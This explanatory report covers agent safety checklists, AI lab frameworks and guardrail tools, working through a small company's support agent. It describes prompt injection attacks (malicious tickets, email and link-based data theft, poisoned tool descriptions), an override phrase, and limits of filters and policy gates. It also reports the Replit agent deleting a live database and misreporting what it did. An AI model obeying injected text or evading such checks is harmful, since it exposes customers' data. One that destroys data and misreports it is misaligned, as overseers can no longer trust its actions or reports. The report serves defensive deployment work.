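# Practitioner safety checklists and AI lab safety frameworks for deploying autonomous agents

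## What has to be decided before an AI agent is put to work?

An autonomous agent is an AI model that works on a task over many steps, using tools to take actions such as running commands or sending messages, without a person approving each step. Businesses use agents to write software, research questions and automate routine office work. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) cites a mid-2025 McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies, in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents.

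Two parties decide whether an agent is put to work. The developer, in this report usually a large AI lab, trains the model and decides whether to release it. The deployer connects the model to tools, data and credentials and gives it a particular job. Security practitioners write checklists for deployers, which list risks or controls to go through before and during a deployment. They also build open-source guardrails, which are software outside the model that inspects, blocks or limits its inputs, outputs or actions. The labs write frameworks for their own decisions. These are published policies on which model capabilities count as dangerous and what the lab must show or do before development or release continues.

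### How an agent runs

A language model on its own only produces text. A harness turns it into an agent. This is the software around the model that gives it instructions, tools, memory and limits. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the harness works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the computer it is running on and the user's request. The model replies with either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool call. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

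The growing prompt also serves as the agent's working memory. The model retains nothing between calls, so Codex resends the history each time, and when the history gets too long for the model, the harness replaces it with a condensed version. An instruction from the first hour of a job may therefore reach the model in the third hour only as part of a summary. Many agents also keep notes or databases between sessions, so a mistake or malicious text saved there can affect much later sessions.

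The organization also has to decide which credentials the agent gets, meaning the passwords, keys and tokens that let a tool into another system. A cloud provider that receives a valid key will generally do what the key permits, whether the request came from an engineer, a model acting in error or a thief. What an agent can do to a company therefore depends more on what its credentials allow than on how its instructions are worded.

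An agent's errors become actions because the harness runs what the model produces. If a chatbot suggests a command that would delete the wrong folder, a person has to copy it first and may notice the mistake, whereas an agent's harness runs the same command directly. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, points out that every tool call has an effect in the world, and that some of those effects are irreversible. The result of a bad step then goes into the next prompt as a fact about the world, and the model plans from there.

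### A coding agent at a small company

Suppose a 40-person company that sells software to other businesses sets up a coding agent to help with customer support. The agent reads incoming support tickets, finds the relevant code in the company's repository (its shared store of source code), edits it and runs commands to test the fix. It can also reach the company's cloud account, where the product and the customer database run, because some bugs show up only in the live system's logs. The company rents the model from an AI lab and has no full-time security staff.

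Anyone who can write to the support address can put words into that model's prompt. A ticket might begin with a complaint about a failed login and then include an instruction to copy the customer table to an outside web address. This is a prompt injection, which is text placed in material an agent reads, such as an email or web page, that the agent obeys as if it were an instruction. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a guide from Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models, gives the example of an email telling an inbox assistant to ignore its earlier instructions and forward the last ten messages to an attacker.

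The weakness comes from the loop. Codex labels each piece of text by its source and ranks the labels, so that a system instruction should outweigh a user's. But the model receives all the text as one long sequence, and it follows the ranking only because it was trained to, with no hard rule to enforce it. Chu observes that harnesses typically add tool output to the prompt without marking how far to trust it, so text from the outside world, the least trustworthy source, is treated as if it came from a trusted one.

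Training against this has helped a good deal. Attackers who had ten tries succeeded about half the time against models released up to July 2025, according to developers' own figures collected in the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that by the spring of 2026, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 roughly 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after a hundred attempts that adapted to its responses, on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. Anyone can write to a support inbox, and senders lose nothing when an attempt fails, so the hundred-attempt figure is the one to plan around there.

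So the company needs controls that still work when the model has acted on the wrong text. The oldest is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the permissions its task needs, for only as long as it needs them. Here that might mean a key that can read the cloud logs but cannot touch the database, and permission to propose code changes but not to publish them. The fullest official advice on least privilege is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with five other cyber agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. In one of its scenarios, an agent that installs security patches has broad write access to company machines. An insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it, even though the insider had no right to delete logs. Security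 people call this a confused deputy. Every customer of the 40-person company is in the insider's position, because customers cannot log in to the cloud account but can write to an agent that can.

The time limit on access is easy to neglect. In another of the agencies' scenarios, the owners of a support-ticket agent give a third-party scheduling component broad access at start-up and never review it. An attacker who takes over the component inherits that access and uses it to reach billing and refunds. The agencies recommend checking authority at each request and issuing credentials that expire when the job is done.

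A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from reaching other systems. The sandbox in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets the agent read files but by default limits its writing to the project folder and turns off the network. If the support agent ran its tests in a sandbox, a mistaken delete command would destroy a working copy of the code and little else. But a sandbox restricts only the tools that run inside it. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers only Codex's own command-line tool. Tools that a user attaches through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting outside services to models, have to enforce their own limits. If a company connected its cloud account this way, a command to delete its database would bypass the sandbox even if the sandbox was on and working.

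Egress control, which limits the outside addresses a system can reach, deals with the other half of the malicious ticket. If the agent can contact only a short list of addresses, it can't send the customer table anywhere else. The list still needs careful thought. Anthropic's engineers came to regard allowing an address as allowing everything that can be done through it. For instance, the support agent needs the site that hosts the company's code, but such a site will usually also accept uploads to a stranger's account.

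The last control, having a person approve each risky step, is weaker than it sounds. Claude Code at first required approval for every write, command or network connection, and Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of the requests. Most of the requests were presumably harmless, so that rate does not by itself prove carelessness, but the engineers also concluded that people paid less attention to each request as they saw more of them. Adding the sandbox cut the number of requests by 84%. The six agencies would reserve approval for actions where a mistake would have serious consequences, such as system resets, outbound network connections and the deletion of critical records. They add that the people who design or run the system should decide which actions qualify, and never the agent. The approver also has to understand the action, so a support manager who cannot read a shell command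 is the wrong person to approve one.

### Two decisions, and what each party can see

The lab has to decide whether a model is fit to release before it knows about this company or its tickets, so it tests for dangers that the model could pose wherever it is used. The frameworks that Bengio and colleagues surveyed concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, on cyberattacks and on models acting autonomously. They typically set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards once a model reaches them. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) defined catastrophic risk by examples such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Losing the customer database could put the 40-person company out of business but would fall far below that scale. Conversely, the company's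 permission settings could not stop another customer from asking the same model for help with a pathogen.

A deployer has to decide whether this agent, with these permissions, is fit for this job. Expert advice on this differs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to grant them broad access to critical systems. Read strictly, that rules out the support agent for as long as it can reach live customer data. Anthropic's engineers report that they now routinely give Claude enough access to take down one of the lab's own internal services, which they would have rejected a year earlier. They reason that restricting agents gives up more of their benefit as they become more useful, so the priority should be limiting the "blast radius", the most damage a failure could do. The two positions are closer than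 they look, because the agencies also want access to widen by stages. But Anthropic has engineers who specialise in containment, and a firm without any has more reason to start with the agencies' limits.

Staufer and colleagues describe an agent that a business builds on another company's platform as a joint product, because the platform cannot foresee every setting in which customers will use it and the customer cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves. Customers also have little published safety information to consult. The researchers' index covers 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025, nearly all of them running on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Only four had a system card (the report a lab publishes on tests, risks and safeguards) that covered the agent as well as its underlying model. The researchers found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of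 the 30 agents, and they found a documented sandbox or similar isolation for nine. Some of the missing tests may exist, since the researchers worked from public documents and what developers told them, but deployers cannot rely on tests they have not seen.

The deployer's answer also goes out of date. A harness contains assumptions about what the model cannot do unaided, and Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) warns that these become outdated as models improve, so builders can remove scaffolding they no longer need. The lab's containment engineers say that more capable models also make fewer plain mistakes but are better at finding routes around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. When the lab ships a new model, the support company's agent can therefore behave differently even if the company has changed nothing itself.

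### Where the two bodies of practice came from

The checklists grew out of web security. In January 2003 the Open Web Application Security Project (OWASP), a volunteer group, published its first list of the ten most critical flaws in web applications. Its press release, *OWASP Identifies Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Vulnerabilities* (Williams, 2003), explained that firewalls missed these attacks because they arrived inside legal web requests. A prompt injection similarly arrives inside an ordinary ticket. OWASP also hoped that buyers would use the list to hold vendors to a minimum standard. It has since added lists for language models and, in December 2025, for agents.

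The lab frameworks began twenty years after that first list and drew on different precedents. When Anthropic (2023) announced its Responsible Scaling Policy that September, it said it had loosely based the policy's safety levels on the American rules for handling dangerous pathogens, and it compared the policy to the testing of cars and aircraft before they go on sale. It credited ARC Evals, a nonprofit evaluation group now called METR, with originating the approach. While the web list had collected flaws that were already common, Anthropic was preparing for models that did not yet exist, and it left its fourth safety level undefined because that level was too far off. By November 2025, at least 12 companies had published or announced such a framework.

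The two camps have always overlapped. Williams ran a company that sold web-application security. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) lists among its expert reviewers the leaders of Microsoft's AI red team (staff who attack their own company's systems to find weaknesses), security specialists from Amazon Web Services, Cisco and Oracle, and people from the US standards institute NIST and Britain's Alan Turing Institute. Microsoft and Amazon are also among the 12 companies that have their own frameworks. Labs also publish advice for people who build agents. Anthropic's engineers refer readers who want more on governance to the six agencies, which in turn refer their readers to OWASP.

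## What do practitioner checklists ask for, and do checklists work?

The best-known checklist for agents is the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which OWASP released in December 2025. OWASP (2025) reported that the work took more than a year and drew on over 100 security researchers, companies and technology vendors. The contributors started from a catalogue of agent threats that OWASP had begun publishing in February 2025. *Agentic Security*, a set of slides by the list's chair (Sotiropoulos, 2026), names JPMorgan, Airbus, and Britain's financial regulator and National Cyber Security Centre among the bodies that took part in the consultation.

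OWASP's list of ten risks is based mostly on expert judgment, supported by incidents where the experts had them. At the launch, Sotiropoulos and colleagues wrote that the risks were not theoretical. They named a real incident or a demonstrated attack for six of the entries, but only described the danger for the other four. Several of the companies that endorsed the list in OWASP's press release sell products that address these risks, so they gain when buyers take the list seriously.

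### The ten risks

OWASP numbers the entries ASI01 to ASI10, after its Agentic Security Initiative. In agent goal hijack (ASI01), a prompt injection makes the agent serve an attacker's goals. Sotiropoulos gives the example of a worker who asks Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an email thread. One message in the thread contains an instruction to reply with the whole conversation and its earlier attachments, and Copilot sends them without the worker clicking on anything. The malicious support ticket at the 40-person company is also agent goal hijack.

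In memory and context poisoning (ASI06), planted text enters the agent's stored notes and distorts its work weeks later. In unexpected code execution (ASI05), the agent writes or fetches a harmful program and runs it. Auto-GPT, an early open-source agent, did this in a demonstration after reading a web page with instructions to download a script. The script then broke out of its container onto the host machine. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities (ASI04) come from third-party tools, prompts and models that the agent loads while it runs. For example, a tool's description, which the agent reads when deciding what to call, can contain hidden instructions. *Production Checklist for Tool-Using AI Agents in Enterprise Apps* (Malandrino, 2026) cites a survey by Hasan and colleagues (2025) that found such poisoned descriptions in about 5.5% of 1,899 open-source servers offering tools through the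 Model Context Protocol.

The controls for these four entries mostly involve trusting less by default. LatticeFlow, a company that evaluates AI systems, gives the fullest breakdown in *OWASP / Agentic Top 10*, which turns the ten entries into 41 controls. Deployers should treat all natural-language input as untrusted, including documents and messages from other agents. They should fix each outside component to an exact version, run generated code in a sandbox without administrator rights, and scan text before it enters the agent's memory. Unverified memories should expire, and deployers should keep snapshots so they can restore a clean copy.

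Tool misuse and exploitation (ASI02) covers harm that an agent does with tools it is allowed to use. In Sotiropoulos's example, an agent has a tool that accepts requests such as "clean old items". An attacker convinces the agent that current records are old, and the agent deletes them without breaking any rule. Identity and privilege abuse (ASI03) covers agents that end up with more authority than anyone intended. A coding assistant with a powerful key to the company's code might pass a task to a less trusted agent and leak the key with it. Anyone who can send requests to the second agent can then make a private repository public.

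For both entries, LatticeFlow lists a separate permission profile for each tool, which sets what the tool may access, how often the agent may call it and which outside addresses it may contact. Like the six cyber agencies, LatticeFlow advises expiring credentials and repeated permission checks. A person should preview and approve any deletion, transfer or publication before it happens. OWASP also recommends "least agency", which extends least privilege from access to decisions, so that an agent gets only as much autonomy as the task needs.

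Two entries apply only where several agents work together. With insecure inter-agent communication (ASI07), an attacker can register a fake agent under a copied description and read or alter the instructions that other agents send it. OWASP recommends signed messages and mutual authentication to prevent this. Cascading failures (ASI08) can happen without an attacker. For example, a security agent might mistake ordinary traffic for an attack and raise an alarm that leads agents downstream to shut down the network. For these failures, OWASP recommends quotas and automatic cut-offs between planning and action.

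Human-agent trust exploitation (ASI09) covers cases where a person approves a harmful action because they trust the agent. For example, a finance worker pays a fraudulent invoice because the agent confidently reports that it has verified the policy requirements. The most useful control is to show the approver a plain risk summary written by something other than the model. Rogue agents (ASI10) covers agents that depart from their purpose, whether because an attacker has taken them over or because their behaviour has drifted. Its controls include a stop switch, a way to revoke credentials immediately and a second agent that monitors the first.

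The same incident can fit more than one entry. In July 2025, a coding agent at Replit deleted a live database and then misreported what it had done. Sotiropoulos classifies this under rogue agents, while Malandrino attributes it to the agent having write access to a database it should never have been able to reach. The classification affects what a deployer does next, since the first suggests monitoring the agent for strange behaviour and the second suggests removing its access. Removing access is easier, and it would have prevented the deletion regardless of why the agent attempted it.

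A small company doesn't need all ten entries. Sotiropoulos matches them to types of deployment, and he leaves out supply chain, inter-agent communication and cascading failures for a single agent that a company builds in-house. The supply chain entry applies as soon as the company connects somebody else's tools.

It is harder to tell whether a deployment meets an item. LatticeFlow pairs some of its controls with checks for agents on Anthropic's managed platform. One check looks for a system prompt that tells the agent to treat its input as untrusted. A deployer can pass it by adding a sentence that the model may not follow, so passing may not make the deployment any safer. Another check looks for safeguards that validate tool output. LatticeFlow found that the platform gives customers no way to add these safeguards, so every deployment fails this check, and only the platform's owner can fix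 that.

### What the incident data changed

In August 2026, OWASP published a new edition of its separate list for applications built on language models. Like earlier editions, it is based on a vote by practitioners, but this time the project also compared the vote with recorded incidents. According to the security firm ReversingLabs, the project gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify.

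SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that excessive agency rose from sixth in the 2025 edition to third in the new one. Excessive agency means giving a system more tools, permissions or autonomy than its job needs. Unbounded consumption, the uncontrolled use of computing resources, rose from tenth to sixth, and misinformation rose from ninth to seventh. Improper output handling, which means passing a model's output to other software without checking it, fell from fifth to tenth.

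Prompt injection stayed first despite few recorded incidents, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) even reports that the top risk almost missed the list. The databases may undercount it. Researchers usually report these attacks to vendors, who fix the flaw before anyone records a loss, and a company whose agent leaked a file may never find out. Alternatively, security people may vote for the attack that interests them most. The data can't show which explanation is right, because nobody knows how many attacks were attempted or how many systems faced them.

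The case for listing excessive agency as a risk is stronger, because the expert vote and the incident record agree on it. Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity sells agent security, told OWASP (2026) that this agreement was clearest for excessive agency and shows companies where to start. The advice for reducing this risk is also the easiest to follow, since it is to give agents fewer tools, with narrower functions and permissions. OWASP has since taken over the Agent Control Standard, which is meant to help enforce such limits while an agent runs.

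Even the new data covers only failures. Without a count of deployments that had a given control and did not fail, it can help rank dangers but can't show which precautions work.

### Four shorter checklists

Most developers will never read the full OWASP document, and many write or borrow a shorter checklist. Four examples illustrate the range. *Safety checklist template*, which its maintainers last verified in May 2026, has 58 items for developers to copy into a project. Malandrino's checklist has ten steps for business software and ends with a table of evidence to collect before launch. Walied's *The Production AI Agent Checklist* draws on experience of running agents and also promotes AgentHelm, a tool built to satisfy the list. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agent Safety Checklist* (2026), by the chief executive of the software vendor Sprinto, consists mainly of questions for a buyer to ask a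 supplier.

| Item | *Safety checklist template* | Malandrino | Walied | eSecurity Planet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate identity for the agent | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Read-only at the start, write access later | No, but read-only wherever the task allows | No, but trial runs in which the system does not act | No, but live databases are read-only or need approval | No |
| Human approval for irreversible or high-risk acts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
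| Logs of what the agent did | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rollback | No | For the agent's own software | For its software and its actions, with tests | No |
| Stop switch | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Prompt injection | Test cases | Test cases and filters | No | No |
| Limits on outside addresses | Yes | No | No | No |
| Backups of the data the agent can change | No | No | No | No |

All four checklists require approval and logs, and three require a stop switch. They agree much less on controls that still work after the model has been fooled. Only *Safety checklist template* limits which outside addresses the agent can contact. Walied says an agent is probably ready for production if readers can answer yes to every question, but the list doesn't cover prompt injection, so the support agent could pass it and still obey the malicious ticket.

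None of the four checklists requires a new agent to start with read-only access and earn write access. Malandrino comes closest with "shadow mode", in which the agent makes decisions that the system does not carry out, and the team compares them with the previous version's. For a company that has never run an agent, a few weeks of shadow mode would probably be more useful than most of the other checklist items.

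On these lists, rollback can mean restoring an earlier version of the agent or undoing the agent's actions. Malandrino covers the first. A working agent combines code, prompts, tools and a particular model, and if the team restores only the code, the old code may run with prompts that mention tools it no longer has. The team should therefore version and restore all four together. Walied also wants every action to have a counterpart that undoes it, with tests to prove that it works. This is good practice, but the worked example shows that automatically undoing an action can do more harm than the original failure. An agent refunds a customer, the confirmation email fails to send, and the system charges the customer again to restore consistency, which most customers would find worse than a missing email. Some actions also have no counterpart. A deleted table, for example, can only be restored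 from a backup, and none of the lists mentions backups.

The best item on any of the four checklists is probably Malandrino's rule that spending caps, rate limits and cut-offs must run in software outside the agent that it can't call or adjust. The agent should find out that it has reached a limit when a request is refused. For the same reason, Malandrino says a team should log each tool call independently and never rely on the agent's own account.

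### Two rules of thumb

Long checklists don't tell a developer which combinations of permissions are dangerous. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", proposed a much shorter test. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. If an agent has all three, an attacker can put instructions in the untrusted content that make the agent send out the private data.

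Removing any one of these prevents that theft, no matter how badly the model has been fooled. This is why Willison prefers the test to products that promise to detect attacks. He calls catching 95% of attacks a failing grade in web security, because an attacker can keep trying. He usually recommends removing the outside channel, since an agent without private data or fresh content is much less useful.

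Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of three properties: [A] it processes untrustworthy input, [B] it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and [C] it can change things or communicate externally. If the job requires all three, the agent needs human supervision or another reliable check. Willison's trifecta covers only data theft, but because [C] includes changing things, Meta's rule also covers attacks that make the agent delete a database or issue a payment.

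Meta gives an example of each permitted pair. A travel assistant reads the web and has access to the user's private details [AB], so it must get confirmation before it books anything. A research assistant browses freely and fills in forms [AC], so it runs in a sandbox without the user's logged-in accounts. An internal coding agent changes production systems [BC], so it reads only material that trusted authors wrote. An agent can also switch pairs partway through a session. For example, it might browse the internet, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens an internal system.

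The rule is easy to apply badly. If an agent reads a ticket and writes a summary for a second agent, it passes on untrusted text, so splitting the job into two sessions achieves little unless something checks the summary. The supervision that Meta requires for agents with all three properties may add little protection, since human reviewers refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands in a test published by Anthropic. Meta also warns that the rule does not protect against ordinary mistakes or excessive privileges. For example, a coding agent that reads only trusted material satisfies the rule but can still delete the wrong table.

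Cutting the outside channel is also harder than it looks. Anthropic tried this in its Claude chat product by letting the model open only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, but the tool also followed links on pages it had already opened. In July 2026, Willison's collection *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* described how the researcher Ayush Paul built a website with a link for each letter of the alphabet and got Claude to spell out the user's name by following the links. Anthropic has since closed the gap.

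Some people at Anthropic now think better models and automatic checks have made the trifecta less important. The company commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to attack its coding agent in July 2026, and none of 720 attempts succeeded while the agent's automatic approval mode was on. Success rates were much higher a year earlier. Willison hopes the result holds up but wants more independent confirmation. He describes an attack he thinks would still work, in which a software package includes instructions for the agent to run a helper program before testing, and the helper steals the data. If the attempts were independent, zero successes in 720 would also be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%, and only for attacks like the ones in the test. For a support inbox that anyone can write to, removing a capability is still safer wherever the company running it can do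 without that capability.

### The support agent goes through a checklist

Suppose an engineer at the 40-person company set up the support agent in an afternoon. The agent uses the engineer's own cloud key, which is stored on the machine where it runs commands. The network is open, and the agent can merge its own code changes. *Safety checklist template* is the most useful of the four lists here because its items are specific enough for a setup like this to fail them.

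The company's first serious failure is in the tools section, where the team has to write down the worst thing each tool could do. The cloud command line could delete the customer database, which nobody had considered because the agent only needed the logs. The checklist also requires read-only permissions wherever the task allows and an account separate from any human's, so the company gives the agent a new account that can only read the logs. This is the most valuable change in the exercise and takes perhaps an hour.

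Another item requires that the agent be unable to read its own keys. The agent fails this too, because it can run commands and so can print any key stored on the same machine. The company moves the key to a small separate service, which fetches the logs on request and returns only their text. An attacker who takes control of the agent through a malicious ticket then can't steal the key from the agent's machine, because it is no longer stored there.

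Limiting outbound traffic to a list of trusted hosts takes longer. The tests download packages from several hosts, and they fail because the first version of the list omits some of them. The engineer adds the missing addresses one by one and sets an alert for any attempt to reach a host that isn't on the list, as the logging section requires. The engineer leaves the code-hosting site off the list because the agent could upload data to a stranger's account there. A separate service submits the agent's proposed changes to the company's repository instead.

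The template classes code merges as irreversible actions, so the agent may no longer merge its own work, and an engineer must approve each change it proposes. This is the company's only kind of approval, which is within the list's recommended maximum of about three. The company also needs a cap on tool calls per session, an alert when a session costs twice the usual amount, a named owner, and a switch that disables the agent without a new software release. Revoking the agent's account can serve as the switch, provided someone other than the engineer knows how to do it.

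The list requires the company to log every tool call with its full contents, but also to keep customers' personal data out of the logs or restrict who can read them. Support tickets contain a lot of personal data, and redacting it all would make the logs much less useful after an incident. The company therefore keeps full logs, limits access to two people, and deletes the logs after 30 days, the minimum retention period on the list.

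The template's testing items are its weakest part. It asks for at least five hand-written test cases, with adversarial cases that include prompt injection. If an attack works one time in twenty, five independent tries will miss it about 77% of the time. Five tests will catch an agent that obeys every malicious ticket, but they will often miss one that obeys only a few.

After these changes, the agent still reads untrusted tickets and private logs, but it can no longer change the live system or send data to an address of its choosing. In Meta's terms, it has gone from having all three properties to having only [AB], and a person controls the one remaining route to the live product. One remaining risk, which the 58 items don't cover, is that an engineer could approve a fix that looks fine but corrupts customer records. The company has never tried to restore its database from a backup, and it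 should do so before the agent goes live.

### Do checklists improve outcomes?

The best evidence on checklists comes from surgery, and it is mixed. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) studied a 19-item World Health Organization list in eight hospitals, from Seattle and London to Ifakara in Tanzania. Surgical teams went through the list aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient left the operating room. The study compared 3,733 patients treated before the hospitals introduced the list with 3,955 treated afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

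Five years later, *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach and colleagues, 2014) examined the adoption of such lists by nearly every hospital in the province. It compared the three months before adoption with the three months after at 101 hospitals, with more than 100,000 procedures in each period. After adjustment for differences between patients, deaths within 30 days went from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant. The data were compatible with a fall of up to about 20% in the odds of death, so a modest benefit is possible, but they rule out anything close to the halving in the earlier study.

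Several things probably explain the difference. The eight-hospital study had no comparison group, so other improvements over the same months, or the effect of being watched, may account for some of the gain. Ontario's hospitals started with much lower death rates, which left less to improve. The two groups also introduced the checklist differently. In the eight-hospital study, local teams worked with the researchers to train staff, and the share of patients who received all six safety steps the researchers tracked rose from 34% to 57%. Ontario required hospitals to report publicly how often they used their checklists, and they reported nearly complete use. But Lucian Leape, a surgeon and patient-safety researcher, argued in an editorial published with the Ontario study that many teams had probably not really used the list. Staff can tick every box without doing the checks, just as a deployer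 can pass one of LatticeFlow's tests with a sentence in a prompt.

No comparable study seems to exist for agents. Such a study would have to follow a group of deployers, record their incidents before and after they adopted a checklist, and compare them with similar companies that did not adopt one. This would be difficult because companies rarely publish minor incidents, serious ones are too rare to count at a single firm, and the underlying model may change several times during the study.

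There is evidence for individual controls. Shi and colleagues (2025), whose work Malandrino cites, tested Progent, a system that enforces detailed rules on which tools an agent may call and with what inputs. On a standard set of attacks, the success rate fell from 70.3% to 7.3% when the system generated the rules automatically, and to zero with rules written by hand. This is a benchmark result, and attackers who study a particular company's rules may do better, but it supports the checklist item that helped the support agent the most.

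The surgical results may also be a poor guide to checklist items like giving an agent a read-only account. A surgical team has to carry out its checklist again at every operation, and the benefit disappears when people stop paying attention. A read-only account is set up once, and the cloud provider then enforces it on every request. Approvals and log reviews, the items that all four short checklists share, are much closer to the surgical case because they work only if someone keeps doing them properly. A company can at least test the permissions directly by having an engineer use the agent's credentials to try to delete a test table.

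## How do open-source guardrail tools work, and how far can they be trusted?

A cloud provider enforces a read-only account, but a deployer has to install most other controls as software. Much of that software is free, and it acts at different points in the agent's loop. Classifiers screen text before the model reads it. Policy gates check a tool call before the harness runs it, and sandboxes limit what the call can touch while it runs. CaMeL, a 2025 research design, restructures the agent itself so that outside text never reaches the model that chooses the actions.

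### Classifiers that screen text

Meta released LlamaFirewall in April 2025 and uses it in production. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool as a "final layer of defense" with three parts. PromptGuard 2, a small model with 86 million parameters, labels each text from a user or tool as harmless or malicious. AlignmentCheck uses a much larger model to compare the agent's reasoning and tool calls with the user's original request, and stops the run if they have diverged from that request. CodeShield uses fixed rules to find insecure patterns in the code an agent writes, such as a database query that includes a user's text unchecked, and holds the code back until the agent fixes it.

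Meta tested LlamaFirewall on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with planted attacks. According to *Cybersecurity for Agents*, the system cut the share of successful attacks from 17.6% to 1.7%. On Meta's private data, PromptGuard 2 caught 97.5% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

The detection rate was lower in other tests. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested 15 classifiers on the output of agents' tools, which consists mostly of records, lists and confirmation messages. At the same false-alarm rate, PromptGuard 2 caught 69.4% of the injected outputs in AgentDojo and 57.9% in τ-bench, a customer service simulation. On BIPIA, an older benchmark of emails, tables and code, it caught 10.4%.

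Liu traces such gaps to training data. A classifier called PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in BIPIA but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo, and its training set included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. Mozilla.ai had tested PIGuard on BIPIA's emails and tables for *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* and judged it a strong defence. At its default setting, PIGuard also flags the harmless message "Password updated.", and it would have interrupted about 60% of AgentDojo's tasks with no attacker present, compared with 2.1% for PromptGuard 2.

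False-alarm rates carried over fairly well between the two agent benchmarks, but detection rates mostly didn't. The 40-person company can therefore estimate how often a classifier would flag harmless text by running a few hundred old tickets and log extracts through it before connecting it. This test wouldn't show how many attacks the classifier would catch.

Other tools use a general-purpose language model to judge the text. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails lets developers put checks, called rails, around a chatbot's conversation. One of these sends each incoming message to a language model with a prompt asking whether to block it. *AgentTrust* (2026) reworded that prompt to ask whether an agent's action was safe, and the rail blocked 96.2% of the safe actions, including `git status`, a command that only lists changed files. NVIDIA built the rail to check chat messages, and a general-purpose model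 with its own short prompt had a false-alarm rate of 7.5% on the same test, so the set-up probably explains much of the failure. Still, a deployer who repurposes a chatbot guardrail for an agent should expect a lot of tuning.

### Why a good filter still lets attacks through

If a filter stops 99% of attacks and each attempt is independent, the probability that it stops all of 100 attempts is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The probability that at least one attack gets through is therefore about 63%, and it rises to about 95% after 300 attempts.

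Real attempts aren't independent. A classifier gives the same text the same score, so 100 copies of one ticket count as a single attempt. A sender who rewrites the ticket after each failure may succeed more often than the arithmetic suggests. Ma, Li and colleagues found in *AutoDojo* (2026) that attackers who adapt to a defence beat most filters far more often than fixed tests imply.

False alarms are also a problem. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, an agent system that makes 10,000 tool calls a day will produce about 100 false alerts daily. If five of those calls are real attacks and the filter catches every one, about 95% of the alerts are still false, and whoever reads them will soon stop reading carefully. Longer jobs are more likely to trigger a false alarm. At the same rate, a job with 30 tool outputs has about a 26% chance of at least one, assuming again that the errors are independent.

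A filter that rarely interrupts ordinary work is still worth running, because it blocks crude attacks and alerts the company to attempts. But it can't be the only safeguard between a stranger's ticket and the customer table.

### Gates that check each tool call

A policy gate checks what the agent is about to do, rather than whether a text looks malicious. The harness pauses each tool call and sends the tool's name and inputs to a separate program, which decides whether the call may run. Apache Magpie, for example, includes a gate that checks every shell command from Claude Code and several similar coding agents. Microsoft publishes a more general one, the Agent Control Specification, which can run checks at eight points between an agent's start-up and shutdown. Its rules are kept in a separate file, so a security team can read and change them without touching the agent's code.

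Suppose the 40-person company gives its support agent an email tool so it can answer customers. A ticket about a failed download includes an instruction to email yesterday's error log to an outside address. The model obeys and requests a call to the email tool, with that address as the recipient and the log as the message.

Before running the call, the harness sends the gate a snapshot containing the tool's name, the recipient, the message, the customer's address from the ticketing system and a record of what the agent has read. The gate can add evidence from other tools, such as a classifier's score. It then applies the company's rules, one of which requires the recipient to match the customer's address on record. The addresses differ, so the gate returns "deny", and the harness reports the refusal to the model and does not send the log. Microsoft's gate can also allow a call, allow it with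 a warning or refer it to a person. If the check crashes, the call does not go ahead.

The attacker's next ticket asks the agent to put the log in its reply. The recipient now matches because the attacker is the customer. To stop this, the company needs a rule that depends on what the agent has already done, such as allowing it to send only replies from a fixed template after it reads the logs. In a similar example from Microsoft, a key for posting to Slack is safe until the agent has read a confidential document. But Microsoft's gate keeps no record between calls, so a rule like this works only if the harness includes the earlier log read in its snapshot.

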